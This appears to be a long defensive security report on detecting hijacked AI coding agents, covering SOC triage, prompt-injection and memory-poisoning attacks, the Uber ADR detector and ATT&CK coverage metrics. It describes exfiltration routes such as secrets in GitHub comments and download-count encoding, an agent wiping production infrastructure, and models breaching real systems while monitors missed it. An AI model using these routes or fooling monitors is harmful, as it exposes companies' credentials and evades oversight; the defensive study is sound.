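Besides checking endpoint telemetry, a company's own SOC can ask the developer whether they own the dashboard, whether they asked for a tunnel, and whose password the agent used. If the developer knows nothing about the activity, an attack becomes a much more likely explanation.

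### Triage in the running example

Suppose the SOC receives an alert that Mira's agent read her AWS credentials file and then contacted a new destination. An analyst could work through it as follows:

1. Revoke the key before looking for the cause. Replacing a key costs Mira a few minutes, and in the example the attacker didn't use it until more than five hours after the theft.
2. Establish whether Mira or the agent ran the command. The command matches tool call 3 in the agent's log, and the approval source "config" shows that she didn't approve it herself.
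3. Find out what Mira had asked for. If the SOC doesn't collect prompts, the analyst has to ask her. She had asked the agent to get the tests running.
4. Compare the actions with that request. Some tests do need AWS access, so reading the file is not conclusive. Sending its contents to an unfamiliar address is much harder to explain.
5. Search what the agent read earlier in the session for that address. The analyst finds it in the library's instruction file, which is strong evidence of a hijack. For alerts under Cursor or VS Code, Elastic also recommends checking for recently installed extensions.
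6. Look for anything that could restart the attack, such as changes to the agent's memory or settings, new LaunchAgents, and copies of the repository on other developers' laptops.

If the search in step 5 finds nothing, the analyst shouldn't automatically record a false alarm, because the attacker may have edited the repository or the agent may have deleted its history. "Undetermined" is more accurate and avoids inflating the SOC's false-alarm rate. A team that records every unexplained alert as a false alarm will later take the high rate as a reason to add exclusions.

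## Attacks carried by model output that existing rules miss

In the running example, the theft of Mira's key left a file read and a connection to an unfamiliar address, so a rule had two events to match. Some attacks on coding agents leave nothing so distinctive. The harmful step is text that the model writes, or a tool call that the agent has permission to make, and EDR has no malicious file, exploit or odd process to record. Four classes of attack have this property:

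| Class | Harmful step | Events that exist | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | The agent writes a security flaw and the developer accepts it | The file edit, the commit, the review and any scan result | Whether planted text led to the flaw |
| Allowed channel | The agent puts secrets in a comment, pull request or web request | The tool call, the connection and the published text | Whether the developer wanted the data to leave; in EDR, the content |
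| Approved service | The agent deletes, shares or alters something it has permission to change | An audit entry under a genuine identity | Who wanted the change |
| Later session | The agent follows an instruction that it stored days earlier | The old change to its memory and the new action | A link between the two sessions |

### Insecure code that a developer accepts

An attacker may be able to get into a company's web application just by causing the company's agent to write a security flaw. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that contains no instruction. They took incomplete Python files from popular projects and changed only the names of functions and variables to suggest an insecure choice, for example by implying that a piece of data was already safe to use. They then gave an agent an ordinary request to complete the file.

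The study used only files that the agents had completed without the target flaw in ten trial runs. After the renaming, six agents using the same mid-sized Qwen model wrote the flaw in 22.5% to 56.0% of attempts, including 25.0% for Claude Code. Bad names in general explain part of this effect, since random names led to flaws in 11.8% of attempts on average, compared with 31.1% for the attacker's names. The study tested none of the leading models, so stronger agents may behave differently.

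Seven code analysers found none of the target flaws in the renamed files, because the files didn't contain the flaws yet. Scanning the agent's finished code is more useful. Chang and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if Bandit or Semgrep, two common code scanners, flagged the target flaw, so a company that ran both on new code would have had a warning for every attempt they counted as successful. Their results leave out any flaw that neither scanner recognises.

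*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) measured how much such scanners overlook. The study tested ten open models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on 700 small pieces of a web application, each with a comment asking for something insecure. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions had a weakness of at least medium severity. Bandit flagged only 21.4% of these. Combining Bandit with a second analyser and a language model judge raised this to 78.4%, or 74.5% by a stricter measure. The true figures could differ, because automated tools also decided which completions were vulnerable and no person checked the results.

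A flaw doesn't prove an attack either, since the same models produced a weakness in 1.7% to 5.1% of completions on ordinary tasks. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines another non-malicious cause, agents copying flaws from surrounding code. Developers can't be relied on to notice these flaws. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, found that assistants write plausible code with incomplete security unless someone asks for more.

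A SOC can still use scan results as events. If the SIEM stores each result with its commit ID, an analyst can trace a flaw to the agent session that introduced it. If several flagged commits come from sessions that had read the same outside file, the analyst has good reason to examine that file.

### Data sent through an allowed channel

In an attack called Comment and Control, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University used GitHub to carry stolen credentials. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, they used text in pull request titles, issues and comments to hijack three agents that run in GitHub's workflows: Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. Claude Code Security Review revealed the credentials as a security finding or in the workflow's log.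 Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes that the attacker needs no outside server, because the credentials come back in a comment or commit.

Review agents normally post comments, and the alert for unapproved addresses suggested earlier for build pipelines would not fire if the job contacts only GitHub. But the company can read the comment, which makes it better evidence than an encrypted connection. A SOC can search new comments, commits and job logs for text in the format of a key, as in the rule suggested for RoguePilot. Encoding the key defeats this search too, and in a public repository somebody may copy the key before the alert arrives.

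All three vendors confirmed the findings. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic then blocked one tool and Google added guardrail text to the system prompt. Guan considers the underlying problem unsolved in both cases, because the agents still have powerful tools and secrets in the same place where they process untrusted text.

Agents outside build pipelines can leak data in the same way. Software Mansion, a software company, lists a May 2025 case in which an issue in a public repository led an agent to copy data from private repositories into a pull request.

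Web requests can carry data out even when they go only to approved sites. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.163. The agent's web-fetch tool could open any page on huggingface.co, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the developer. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an attacker who had planted text in the session could make the agent fetch files from the attacker's repository in a pattern that encoded stolen data. The attacker could then read the data from the download counts.

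EDR would record at most some connections to a well-known site. Claude Code's own records would include the full addresses if the company had turned on tool details, but those addresses might not contain anything that looks like a key. A more promising sign would be many fetches from one repository unrelated to the developer's task.

The same problem could arise with any approved site where an attacker can open an account and see who requested what. PromptArmor (2026), a security company, recommends limiting which domains an agent can reach, but warns that data can also leave through domains that companies commonly allow.

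### Harmful changes through an approved service

Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. According to Software Mansion, Alexey Grigorev described in March 2026 how an AI agent wiped production infrastructure by running a Terraform command. No attacker was involved, but a hijacked agent could run the same command under the same identity. The AWS log would then contain a series of valid deletions by a valid role.

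A SOC can alert whenever an agent role deletes a production database, because the company would want to know about the deletion whatever the reason. Smaller changes are harder to judge. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) asked agents to create calendar events in a simulated workspace. A hijacked agent created the event the user wanted but also added the attacker's account as an attendee. In a real company, the calendar's log would show an employee's account inviting somebody from outside, which happens every day.

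Checking whom an agent is writing to doesn't solve the detection problem, because the check can flag legitimate messages. Leong (2026) tested such a check in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, and it flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses.

The agent is also unlikely to warn anyone. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents with malicious skill files (instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task). The agents explicitly recognised the file as a threat in only 1.99% of runs. The paper compares a hijacked agent to a "privileged insider" because it can move through the company's network with authorised credentials.

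### Planted instructions that act in a later session

In the calendar test, the agent added the extra attendee because of an instruction it had stored earlier. Huang and colleagues first gave Claude Code or OpenClaw a source (text, an image or a PDF) that contained a request to remember a rule, and asked an unrelated question about the source. In a new session, they asked the agent to do an ordinary task that the rule applied to.

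Claude Code stored the rule in 66.9% of trials, and the stored rule leaked data in 81.7% of the later-session trials. The figures for OpenClaw were 73.7% and 55.5%. Both agents used DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the rates may not apply to Claude Code with Anthropic's own models. Other models have the same general problem. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used planted content to make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that a single poisoned observation could change an agent's behaviour in later sessions, though the effect varied considerably between memory systems.

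An analyst who examines only the session with the poisoned source may find no harm. Claude Code with Qwen3-Max leaked data in 6.4% of trials during that first session but in 70.0% of the later-session trials.

To connect the two sessions, the SOC needs a record of the agent retrieving the stored rule. In Leong's tests, this record existed when the agent could get the attacker's details only by calling a logged memory tool. All 289 successful attacks of this kind included a retrieval before the data left. If the software around the model adds memories to the prompt automatically, the tool-call log contains no retrieval. OpenTelemetry has separate record types for retrieval and memory, so a company can log this step if its agents support them.

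The retrieval record would make a poor alert, because agents also consulted their memory before sending a message in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless runs, depending on the model. If 1% of sessions contained attacks, at most 3.85% of alerts would be real. Monitoring the memory file on disk has a similar weakness, as the tests by Chen and colleagues showed. Both records are more useful for tracing the source of a suspicious action that an analyst has already found. The SOC should therefore keep old versions of memory files, or at least a dated record of each change and the session that made it.

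### Rules on effects or records of prompts

One view is that rules on effects are enough, because an attacker must still read, run, change or send something. The rules by Hernández and Lo Prete take this approach. Elastic also found the tunnel on the developer's Mac through its effects, but considers validating such alerts the hard part. The main advantage is that however often attackers reword a planted instruction, they still have to send the stolen data out.

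Crosley's *Silent Egress* argues that prompt-layer protections inspect an agent's text and can miss its actions. It summarises an experiment in which hidden text in a web page's metadata led an agent to send out secrets in 89% of 480 runs. Most of these attacks got past checks on the agent's output because the agent gave the user a normal, helpful answer.

The opposing view is that the SOC must see prompts and tool calls, because the same effect can be harmless or malicious. CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) argues that companies must monitor the prompt layer as they would any other critical layer. CrowdStrike sells a product for this, but Li, Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *ADR* (2026) after building their own system at Uber. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a support ticket, and the agent reads SSH keys and makes a web request.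 Either action might be normal in another task, but neither fits this request.

Rules on effects detect data sent through an allowed channel fairly well if the SOC collects the effects at a point where it can read their content. On GitHub, it needs the text of comments and commits, and for web fetches, it needs tool calls with their full URLs. Both sides of the debate could accept tool calls as evidence, since a tool call records both what the model asked for and what the agent did.

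Insecure code is hard to detect with either approach. A flaw may not affect the company until somebody exploits it months later, so the SOC needs scan results long before then. Prompt records would help if a comment in the code had asked for the flaw, but in the NameTrap attack they would contain only a normal request and a file with plausible variable names.

Harmful changes made through an approved service are the strongest reason to collect prompts. An extra attendee looks harmless in the calendar log but is suspicious if the user's prompt named only one colleague. Without the prompt, the SOC can alert only on changes serious enough to investigate every time.

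When an agent follows a planted instruction in a later session, a detection rule based on effects may catch the final action, and the user's request in that session can show that the user didn't ask for it. Neither the alert nor the request shows where the instruction came from. A copy of the full model input would include the stored instruction if the software had loaded it, but the analyst would still need older records to find the document it came from.

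The first view is right that every one of these attacks has an effect, but the effect may come too late or be identical to normal work. For most SOCs, it seems sensible to start with rules on effects, then add rules on tool calls and their arguments. Collecting prompts is worth the loss of privacy mainly for agents that can change or share important things through approved services.

### How ADR works

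Uber has used Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR) for more than ten months, and by the time of the paper it covered over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Li and colleagues report both benchmark and production results, which makes ADR a useful test of how much a SOC gains from seeing prompts.

The ADR sensor runs on employees' MacBooks once an hour, for an average of 0.182 seconds. It reads the local history files of Cursor, Cline (another coding agent) and Claude Code, and reconstructs each session from four kinds of record:

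- the user's prompts
- the agent's written reasoning
- MCP tool calls, with their arguments and results
- the configured MCP servers and installed software packages

Uber chose this over an MCP gateway because a gateway captures only part of the session and requires changes to the agents' software. However, a hijacked agent could delete its history before the next hourly run, and any alert may come an hour after the theft.

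Detection has two stages. First, a language model (GPT-4o in the tests) screens every session and dismisses only those that look clearly harmless. A stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4) then investigates the rest. It can read the source code of the tools the agent used, look up known attack techniques and check the company's policies.

Before deployment, a separate program called the Explorer searches for attacks that ADR might miss. One agent invents variants of known attacks, another runs them in a sandbox, and a third adds the most useful ones to the guidance for the second detection stage. The Explorer scores each variant as

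*F* = *ε* × *σ* × *τ*^1.2

where *ε* is how far the attack progressed, *σ* is how harmless it looked and *τ* is how much damage it could do. Variants with high scores survive and become the starting point for the next round.

The two stages also control the cost. In the benchmark, the first stage alone settled 40.7% of tasks, at $0.017 and 2.3 seconds each. Tasks that needed both stages cost $0.029 and took 29.7 seconds each. The average cost was $0.024 per task, so if production sessions cost about the same, Uber would pay roughly $240 a day for 10,000 sessions a day.

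### What ADR detected and missed

The researchers built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, with 302 tasks, of which 42 were attacks. It covers 17 attack techniques and uses 133 MCP servers, and an average task involves 28.5 tool calls. They also tested ADR on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection with 93 tasks. They compared it with three other detectors:

- ALRPHFS compares an agent's behaviour with 301 known attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a language model.
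- GuardAgent uses a language model to check actions against 47 security policies.
- LlamaFirewall, from Meta, combines a small prompt classifier with fixed rules.

| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks detected (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks detected (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
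| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR detected 67% of the attacks in ADR-Bench and all of those in AgentDojo. ADR-Bench probably favours ADR, since the same team built both, partly from Uber's own experience. Some of ADR's advantage also comes from information that most detectors don't have. Without access to the tools' source code, its detection rate fell to 57.1%.

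Li and colleagues break the 14 missed attacks down by tactic, but don't explain individual misses:

- Six of the 19 attacks on initial access and execution, a group that includes indirect prompt injection and tools that change after approval.
- Four of the five permission-abuse attacks, in which an agent misuses excessive permissions or somebody impersonates an agent.
- Four of the nine attacks on reasoning and data, such as poisoned data and the gradual hijacking of an agent's long-term goals.

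ADR detected all nine attacks in the other two groups, which covered bypassing security controls and disrupting operations.

ADR detected only one of the five permission-abuse attacks, which is some evidence against the view that prompts and tool calls close the gap. These attacks resemble harmful changes made through an approved service, where the user's request should help detection most. Five attacks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason to test this class separately before relying on a prompt-level detector for it.

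Some misses probably came from the first stage. Removing it raised detection to 80.5%, but also led to two false alarms and increased the cost by 29%. A SOC that can afford to run the second stage on every session might prefer to skip the first for its most sensitive agents.

Zero false alarms in 260 harmless tasks is a good result, but with that sample the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%. At that rate, if one session in 1,000 contained an attack, only about one alert in 18 would be real.

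ADR was noisier in production. Of the alerts it sent to Uber's analysts, 34% were real problems, 17% were correct but harmless, mostly from Uber's own security testers, and 49% were false alarms. Many false alarms came from long sessions on large codebases. The researchers point out that ADR deliberately escalates complex sessions, so false alarms in production aren't directly comparable with those on the benchmark.

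The most common real problem was credential exposure. ADR found hundreds of passwords and keys that had accidentally left Uber's network, which is valuable but isn't the same as finding a hijacked agent. ADR also detected the two hijackings that Li and colleagues describe, but both were staged. One was an internal exercise, and the other re-created a published attack in which a poisoned support ticket made Cursor steal credentials.

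Credentials were often exposed before an analyst saw an alert, so Uber added a hook that checks each prompt for secrets before it reaches the model, using text patterns and a measure of randomness. The hook correctly identified 206 credentials and raised six false alarms, a precision of 97.2%. For secrets with a recognisable format, it was quicker and cheaper than a language model.

Uber's legal and privacy teams reviewed ADR before deployment. The company redacts secrets where it can, keeps the records for 13 months and lets only security staff access them.

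### Prompt classifiers and commercial sensors

A prompt classifier checks text sent to or from a model and estimates whether it contains an attack. Commercial prompt-layer sensors combine classifiers with a record of who used which agent, what they asked and what came back. These sensors could give a SOC the planted text that EDR never records, and some can block it before the model acts. CrowdStrike's product covers laptops, MCP servers, gateways and online services, so it could also reduce the work of joining records from different agents.

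Published accuracy figures need careful interpretation because they depend heavily on the test used. CrowdStrike advertises up to 99% efficacy in under 30 milliseconds, but the figure comes from internal tests and is given without a false-alarm rate. LlamaFirewall detected 37 of 38 attacks on AgentDojo, where the attacks are prompt injections, but only 8 of 42 on ADR-Bench, which covers a much wider range of attacks.

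Attackers can also make an instruction harder to recognise. The techniques CrowdStrike added to its list in July 2026 include a rule that does nothing until a chosen event occurs, and a command split into harmless-looking pieces that the model reassembles. A classifier that checks each piece of text separately could miss both. The NameTrap attack is even harder to detect because it contains no instruction for a classifier to find.

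Skill files need their own check because ordinary code scanners don't look for malicious instructions in plain text. *SkillGate* (2026) compares each file with 530 text patterns, including 428 derived from ATT&CK and 102 from Sigma rules. To keep costs down, it sends only the suspicious sections to a language model, so a malicious instruction that matches none of the patterns never reaches the model.

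A different kind of classifier uses the model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Hidden in Memory*, the best of these scored 0.93 to 0.99 at separating poisoned from clean examples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a company that uses a model through a vendor's API normally can't see this activity, so for now only the vendor could use such a classifier.

### Harm with no outside attacker

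In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and used credentials from a computer that installed it. A SOC could log the upload and the login, and ATT&CK has labels for such actions. But ATT&CK is a catalogue of adversary behaviour, and it fits this incident poorly because nobody had planted an instruction and there was no intruder to remove. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because they treated the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated as true.

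## Counting coverage from the rule set

SOCs often report detection coverage as a heatmap of the ATT&CK catalogue, with every technique that has a rule shown in green. People can easily read too much into the percentage of techniques that are green. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, spoke to a risk-assessment company whose customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". The percentage needs extra care with coding agents, because a rule can have the right technique tag and still not match anything an agent does.

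### The formula and its denominator

The usual formula is:

coverage = techniques in scope with at least one rule ÷ techniques in scope

The result depends heavily on the scope. In the table below, an invented SOC has rules for 90 ATT&CK entries, counting techniques and sub-techniques separately. The number of macOS entries is also invented.

| Scope | Entries in scope | Entries with a rule | Coverage |
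|---|---|---|---|
| All of Enterprise ATT&CK, version 20 | 706 | 90 | 13% |
| Entries that apply to macOS | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| The ranked list for coding agents | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The SOC has the same rules in all three rows. The whole catalogue is a poor target because it includes behaviour that a company can't log, such as an intruder reading about its staff on social media. A single platform is a better scope for deciding which sensors to buy. The ranked list is the most relevant to attacks on coding agents, but the SOC wrote it and could raise its coverage by leaving out techniques that are difficult to detect. This list omits Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), so a SOC could report 100% coverage without being able to detect any injection. The SOC should therefore name the omitted techniques next to the coverage figure.

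A coverage figure should also specify whether it counts sub-techniques. If it counts only the 227 parent techniques, one rule for Unix Shell (T1059.004) marks all of T1059 as covered, including PowerShell.

A SOC can weight coverage by priority by dividing the total score of the covered techniques by the total score of all techniques in scope. The scores in the ranked list total 51. A SOC with rules for only the top five techniques covers 38 points (75%), and one with rules for only the bottom five covers 13 (25%), though the unweighted formula gives 50% for both. Since the scores are rough, the weighted figure is more useful for comparing two plans than as a measure of security.

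### Four counts of the same 20 techniques

In this invented example, a SOC has 20 techniques in scope. Each row of the table counts only techniques that passed the row above.

| What the SOC counts | Techniques | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A rule has the technique's tag | 14 | 70% |
| The needed logs arrive from developers' machines | 11 | 55% |
| The rule fires in a test | 8 | 40% |
| The rule still fires after the SOC adds exclusions for agents | 5 | 25% |

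The SOC could truthfully report any of these four percentages, but only the last estimates what share of the techniques it would detect if a hijacked agent used them.

The second row has three fewer techniques because the logs lack the fields that the rules search. With Claude Code's default export, for example, a rule that looks for a credentials file in the command can't match. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, which those logs don't contain. The problem seems common. Hanley (2026), in *KQL Detection of the Week*, looked at 22 new detections from one week in August and found that more than half depended on a field or event type that some companies don't have, and fail silently without it.

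The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has a method for working out which logs defenders need to detect a technique. It starts with the data components on the technique's ATT&CK page, finds log sources that supply them, and checks whether public Sigma and Elastic rules already use each source.

Another three techniques drop out in the third row because their rules don't fire in a test. A rule might, for instance, contain a faulty condition or use the wrong file name for the agent. The last three have rules that fire when a tester types the command by hand but not when an agent runs it, because the SOC excluded agents from those rules to reduce false alarms.

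Nine of the 14 techniques that already have a rule still go undetected when an agent uses them. A manager who sees only the 70% coverage figure would probably pay for rules for the six techniques that have none. Turning on a log field or narrowing an exclusion may take less work than writing a new rule. A SANS scorecard separates some of these problems by rating data quality, visibility and detection individually, but a SOC would need to add its own column for exclusions that apply to agents.

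### What commercial rule sets cover

Virkud and colleagues published the main academic study of these percentages in 2024. They took rules from three commercial products and Sigma's public collection as of October 2022, and counted how many of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK had at least one rule, ignoring sub-techniques.

| Rule set | Rules | Techniques with a rule | Coverage | Coverage from high-risk rules only |
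|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | No risk scores |

About half of the coverage from Splunk and Elastic came only from rules with low or medium risk scores, whose alerts analysts are less likely to investigate first. The number of rules per technique also varied widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, the misuse of trusted system programs (T1218), while about a tenth of techniques had only one rule.

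Fifty-three of the techniques (28%) had no rule in any of the three commercial products. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions to find out why, sometimes giving more than one reason for a technique. For 21 techniques, the suggested detection methods were ineffective, and MITRE warned of the problem in 14 of these cases. Thirteen techniques target systems other than endpoints, and eight involve third-party sites that the victim doesn't control. To reach 100% coverage, a vendor would therefore have to publish many rules that hardly work.

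Nine of the 53 techniques depend on software or settings that differ between customers. One is Steal Application Access Token (T1528), which ranked second in the priorities for coding agents. The vendors may have added rules for it since 2022, but a SOC should still expect to write some of its own, because only the company knows, for example, which build job should be using a particular token.

Products also label the same threat differently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as malware or known groups, that were named in rules from at least two products. For 19 of them (51%), no two products shared a technique label. Overall, 37 of the 296 labels (12.5%) matched across products. Some disagreement is reasonable, because two rules about the same group may detect different activities. But Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious uses of nslookup, a program that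 looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled its rule command and control (T1071), and Splunk labelled its rule data theft (T1048).

A MITRE employee told the researchers that this variety might not be a problem and could even be good. That seems fair when an analyst uses the labels to understand an alert. But the variety is a problem for coverage percentages, because a company that replaced one of these products with the other would see a different technique marked as covered for practically the same rule.

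Later figures come mainly from vendors. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports a finding by CardinalOps, which would mean that companies' SIEMs cover about 21% of the catalogue. This is less than half of what the commercial rule sets offered in 2022, perhaps because companies use only some of the available rules. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers of another vendor, Conifers, had reliable detections for 64% of techniques on average. However, Conifers counted only techniques relevant to each customer, and included endpoint, cloud and email tools as well as SIEMs. The two figures have different denominators, so comparing them can't show whether coverage is improving.

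Conifers also assessed 14,652 detections and found that 47% of those in an average organisation needed attention. Some had faulty logic, searched the wrong table or relied on logs that had stopped arriving. Others duplicated an existing rule or raised so many false alarms that analysts ignored them. Coverage dashboards still listed all of them as deployed. The research supports Conifers' case for using AI to close these gaps, so the 47% may be somewhat high, but a SOC can check its own rules for these faults.

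### When the percentage moves but detection doesn't

A tag is the analyst's description of a rule, and the SIEM does not check it. Adding a tag raises coverage immediately, even if the rule has never fired.

One rule can also have many tags. In the study by Virkud and colleagues, 349 of the commercial rules (15.5%) were tagged with more than one technique. A Splunk rule for unusual programs starting PowerShell had six technique tags, under five tactics. Which tags applied depended on the program that started PowerShell, so a test with one such program would confirm only some of them. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024), which counts public rules for each technique, warns that one rule may appear under several techniques.

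Counting tags can greatly overstate coverage when the rules are for agents. Elastic's rule for programs started by OpenClaw, described earlier, has 11 ATT&CK tags. A company that imports it could turn 11 boxes green on its coverage map even if nobody there uses OpenClaw. A SOC can avoid this by counting a tag only when a test of that technique has triggered the rule.

A new catalogue version can reduce coverage without any change to the rules. ATT&CK grew from 191 techniques in version 11 to 227 in version 20. If a product had rules for the same 100 techniques throughout, its coverage would have fallen from 52% to 44%. A dashboard may also stop counting rules whose technique number no longer exists. This could exclude many rules at once, because Impair Defenses (T1562), since replaced, was among the ten most common techniques in the three commercial rule sets. The SANS scorecard template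 is also out of date, as it lists 14 tactics and ATT&CK has had 15 since version 19.

Inactive rules cause the opposite error. A dashboard that takes its data from the folder where the SOC stores its rules will count rules that nobody enabled and rules that an analyst turned off because they were too noisy. Detections built into a vendor's product are a related problem because the SOC often can't edit them. Markovic explains that the SOC then has to suppress a noisy detection or accept the noise. If it suppresses the detection on every laptop that runs a coding agent, the box may stay green although the SOC no longer receives alerts from those laptops for that detection.

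### Implementation coverage, robustness and precision

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid* project (2026) tries to measure what a green box on a coverage heatmap doesn't show. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains the project's two main ideas, implementation coverage and detection quality.

An implementation is a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique. An attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows (T1053.005) through PowerShell, by changing the registry, with the program schtasks.exe, or from an XML file, and each route can leave different records. For one technique:

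implementation coverage = implementations that the rules can detect ÷ implementations identified

If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two of them, implementation coverage is 25%, but a heatmap would show the technique as covered.

Detection quality has two parts, robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or change the signal that a rule relies on. Precision is how well the signal separates malicious activity from harmless activity. A signal can be strong on one and weak on the other. For example, a file hash is precise but easy to change, while some events that an attacker cannot avoid also happen all day in normal work.

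The two laptop rules from the running example show how the measures differ. The simple rule matches shell commands that contain the path of the AWS credentials file. The broader one, `secret_read`, matches when the agent or a program it started opens the file. The three implementations and the ratings below are illustrative.

| | Simple rule | `secret_read` |
|---|---|---|
| A shell command names the file | Detected | Detected |
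| A script that the agent saved earlier opens the file | Missed | Detected |
| The agent's built-in tool opens the file | Missed | Detected |
| Implementation coverage | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Robustness | Low: the agent can move into the folder first | Higher: all three have to open the file |
| Precision | Moderate | Low: Amazon's own program opens the file in normal use |

Both rules make T1552.001 green. `secret_read` is clearly better at detecting the theft if the sensor records file reads, but it is less precise. The correlation rule described earlier improves precision by also requiring a connection to a new destination, but loses some coverage.

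The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting The Pyramid v2.0.0*, an earlier version of the project, ranks robustness on five levels. The examples for coding agents are suggestions.

| Level | What the signal depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short-lived value | The web address in the planted text |
| 2 | A tool that the attacker brings | The options of a tunnelling program that the attacker installs |
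| 3 | A tool that was already there | The option that starts Claude Code without approval |
| 4 | Behaviour common to some implementations | A process under the agent opens the AWS credentials file |
| 5 | Behaviour common to every implementation | A process reads any file that contains a credential |

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense ranks level 3 above level 2 because an attacker may find it harder to modify tools that the target organisation manages. An attacker can avoid a level 4 signal only by using a substantially different implementation, and can't avoid a level 5 signal at all. The highest level is not always practical, as the level 5 example shows, because a SOC has no complete list of files that contain credentials.

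The model separately classifies signals by whether they come from an application, user mode or the kernel. This matters for agents because a hijacked agent can probably interfere with its own export, which is an application record, more easily than with a kernel sensor's record of the same action.

The 2026 release automates much of the scoring. A program called the Detection Coverage Calculator reads Sigma rules, identifies the fields they use, and compares them with a catalogue of implementations. A scoring dictionary supplies standard robustness and precision values for each field, so an analyst doesn't have to rate every rule by hand. The results go into a spreadsheet.

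For coding agents, the calculator has two limitations. Its field mappings cover only Sysmon and Windows Security events, so a SOC would have to score rules for Macs, CloudTrail or agent records itself. The catalogue also contains only known implementations, which the Center used a language model to extract from ATT&CK and the Atomic Red Team tests. An agent given only a goal may choose an implementation that nobody has listed. If someone found a ninth way to create a scheduled task, coverage would fall from 2/8 to 2/9 without any change to the rules.

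The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has applied these measures in two case studies. *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 Sigma rules for Windows Security logs and concluded that their ATT&CK mappings alone didn't show how deep or how good the coverage was. The second tested Windows rules against the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that mostly uses programs already on its victims' computers, and found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage, robustness and precision. A hijacked agent also mostly uses legitimate programs, so rules for detecting hijacked agents probably have the same weakness, though neither study tested any.

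### A coverage table for agents

One technique often needs several rules because it leaves different records in different places. For example, an attacker using Account Manipulation (T1098) might add an SSH login key on a laptop, which changes a file, or create a new access key in AWS, which CloudTrail records as `CreateAccessKey`. A rule for one can't detect the other. Records can also differ between the editor and the terminal on the same laptop, because a built-in editing tool may add the SSH key without leaving a process record.

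The table below separates techniques by stage of attack and by environment. It covers seven of the 20 techniques in the earlier example, and its entries are also invented. "Cloud" includes code hosts and build pipelines. Each cell names the behaviour to detect, then the furthest point the SOC has reached: no rule, tag only, logs arrive, fires in a test, or fires for agents.

| Stage | Technique | Editor | Terminal | Cloud |
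|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | T1195.001, Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools | New extension appears: no rule | Agent installs a tampered package: tag only | Build job installs an unfamiliar package: fires in a test |
| Injected instruction | T1698, Indirect Prompt Injection | Planted text in a file the agent reads: no rule | Planted text in command output: no rule | Planted text in an issue: no rule |
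| Tool call | T1083, File and Directory Discovery | Built-in search of the home directory: no rule | Shell command scans the disk: fires in a test | Pipeline agent searches outside its project: no rule |
| Effect | T1552, Unsecured Credentials | Built-in tool reads a key file: logs arrive | Program under the agent reads a key file: fires for agents | Hosted agent reads a secrets file: no rule |
| Effect | T1528, Steal Application Access Token | Token appears in a tool argument: tag only | Program reads a stored token: fires in a test | Somebody uses a job's token after the job ends: fires for agents |
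| Effect | T1098, Account Manipulation | Built-in tool adds an SSH key: tag only | Shell command adds an SSH key: fires for agents | Agent role creates an access key: fires for agents |
| Effect | T1567, Exfiltration Over Web Service | Web tool fetches many files from one unrelated site: no rule | New destination after a secret is read: fires for agents | Key appears in a public comment: logs arrive |

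On a heatmap, six of the seven techniques would be green (86%). Of the 21 cells, 13 have a rule (62%), but only five have one that fires for agents (24%). None of those five is in the editor column, so an agent that used only its built-in tools could steal and upload a key without triggering an alert. The SOC should probably start with the built-in reading tool, because T1552 has the highest priority. The tool's logs already arrive, so correcting the rule's conditions may be enough to make it work.

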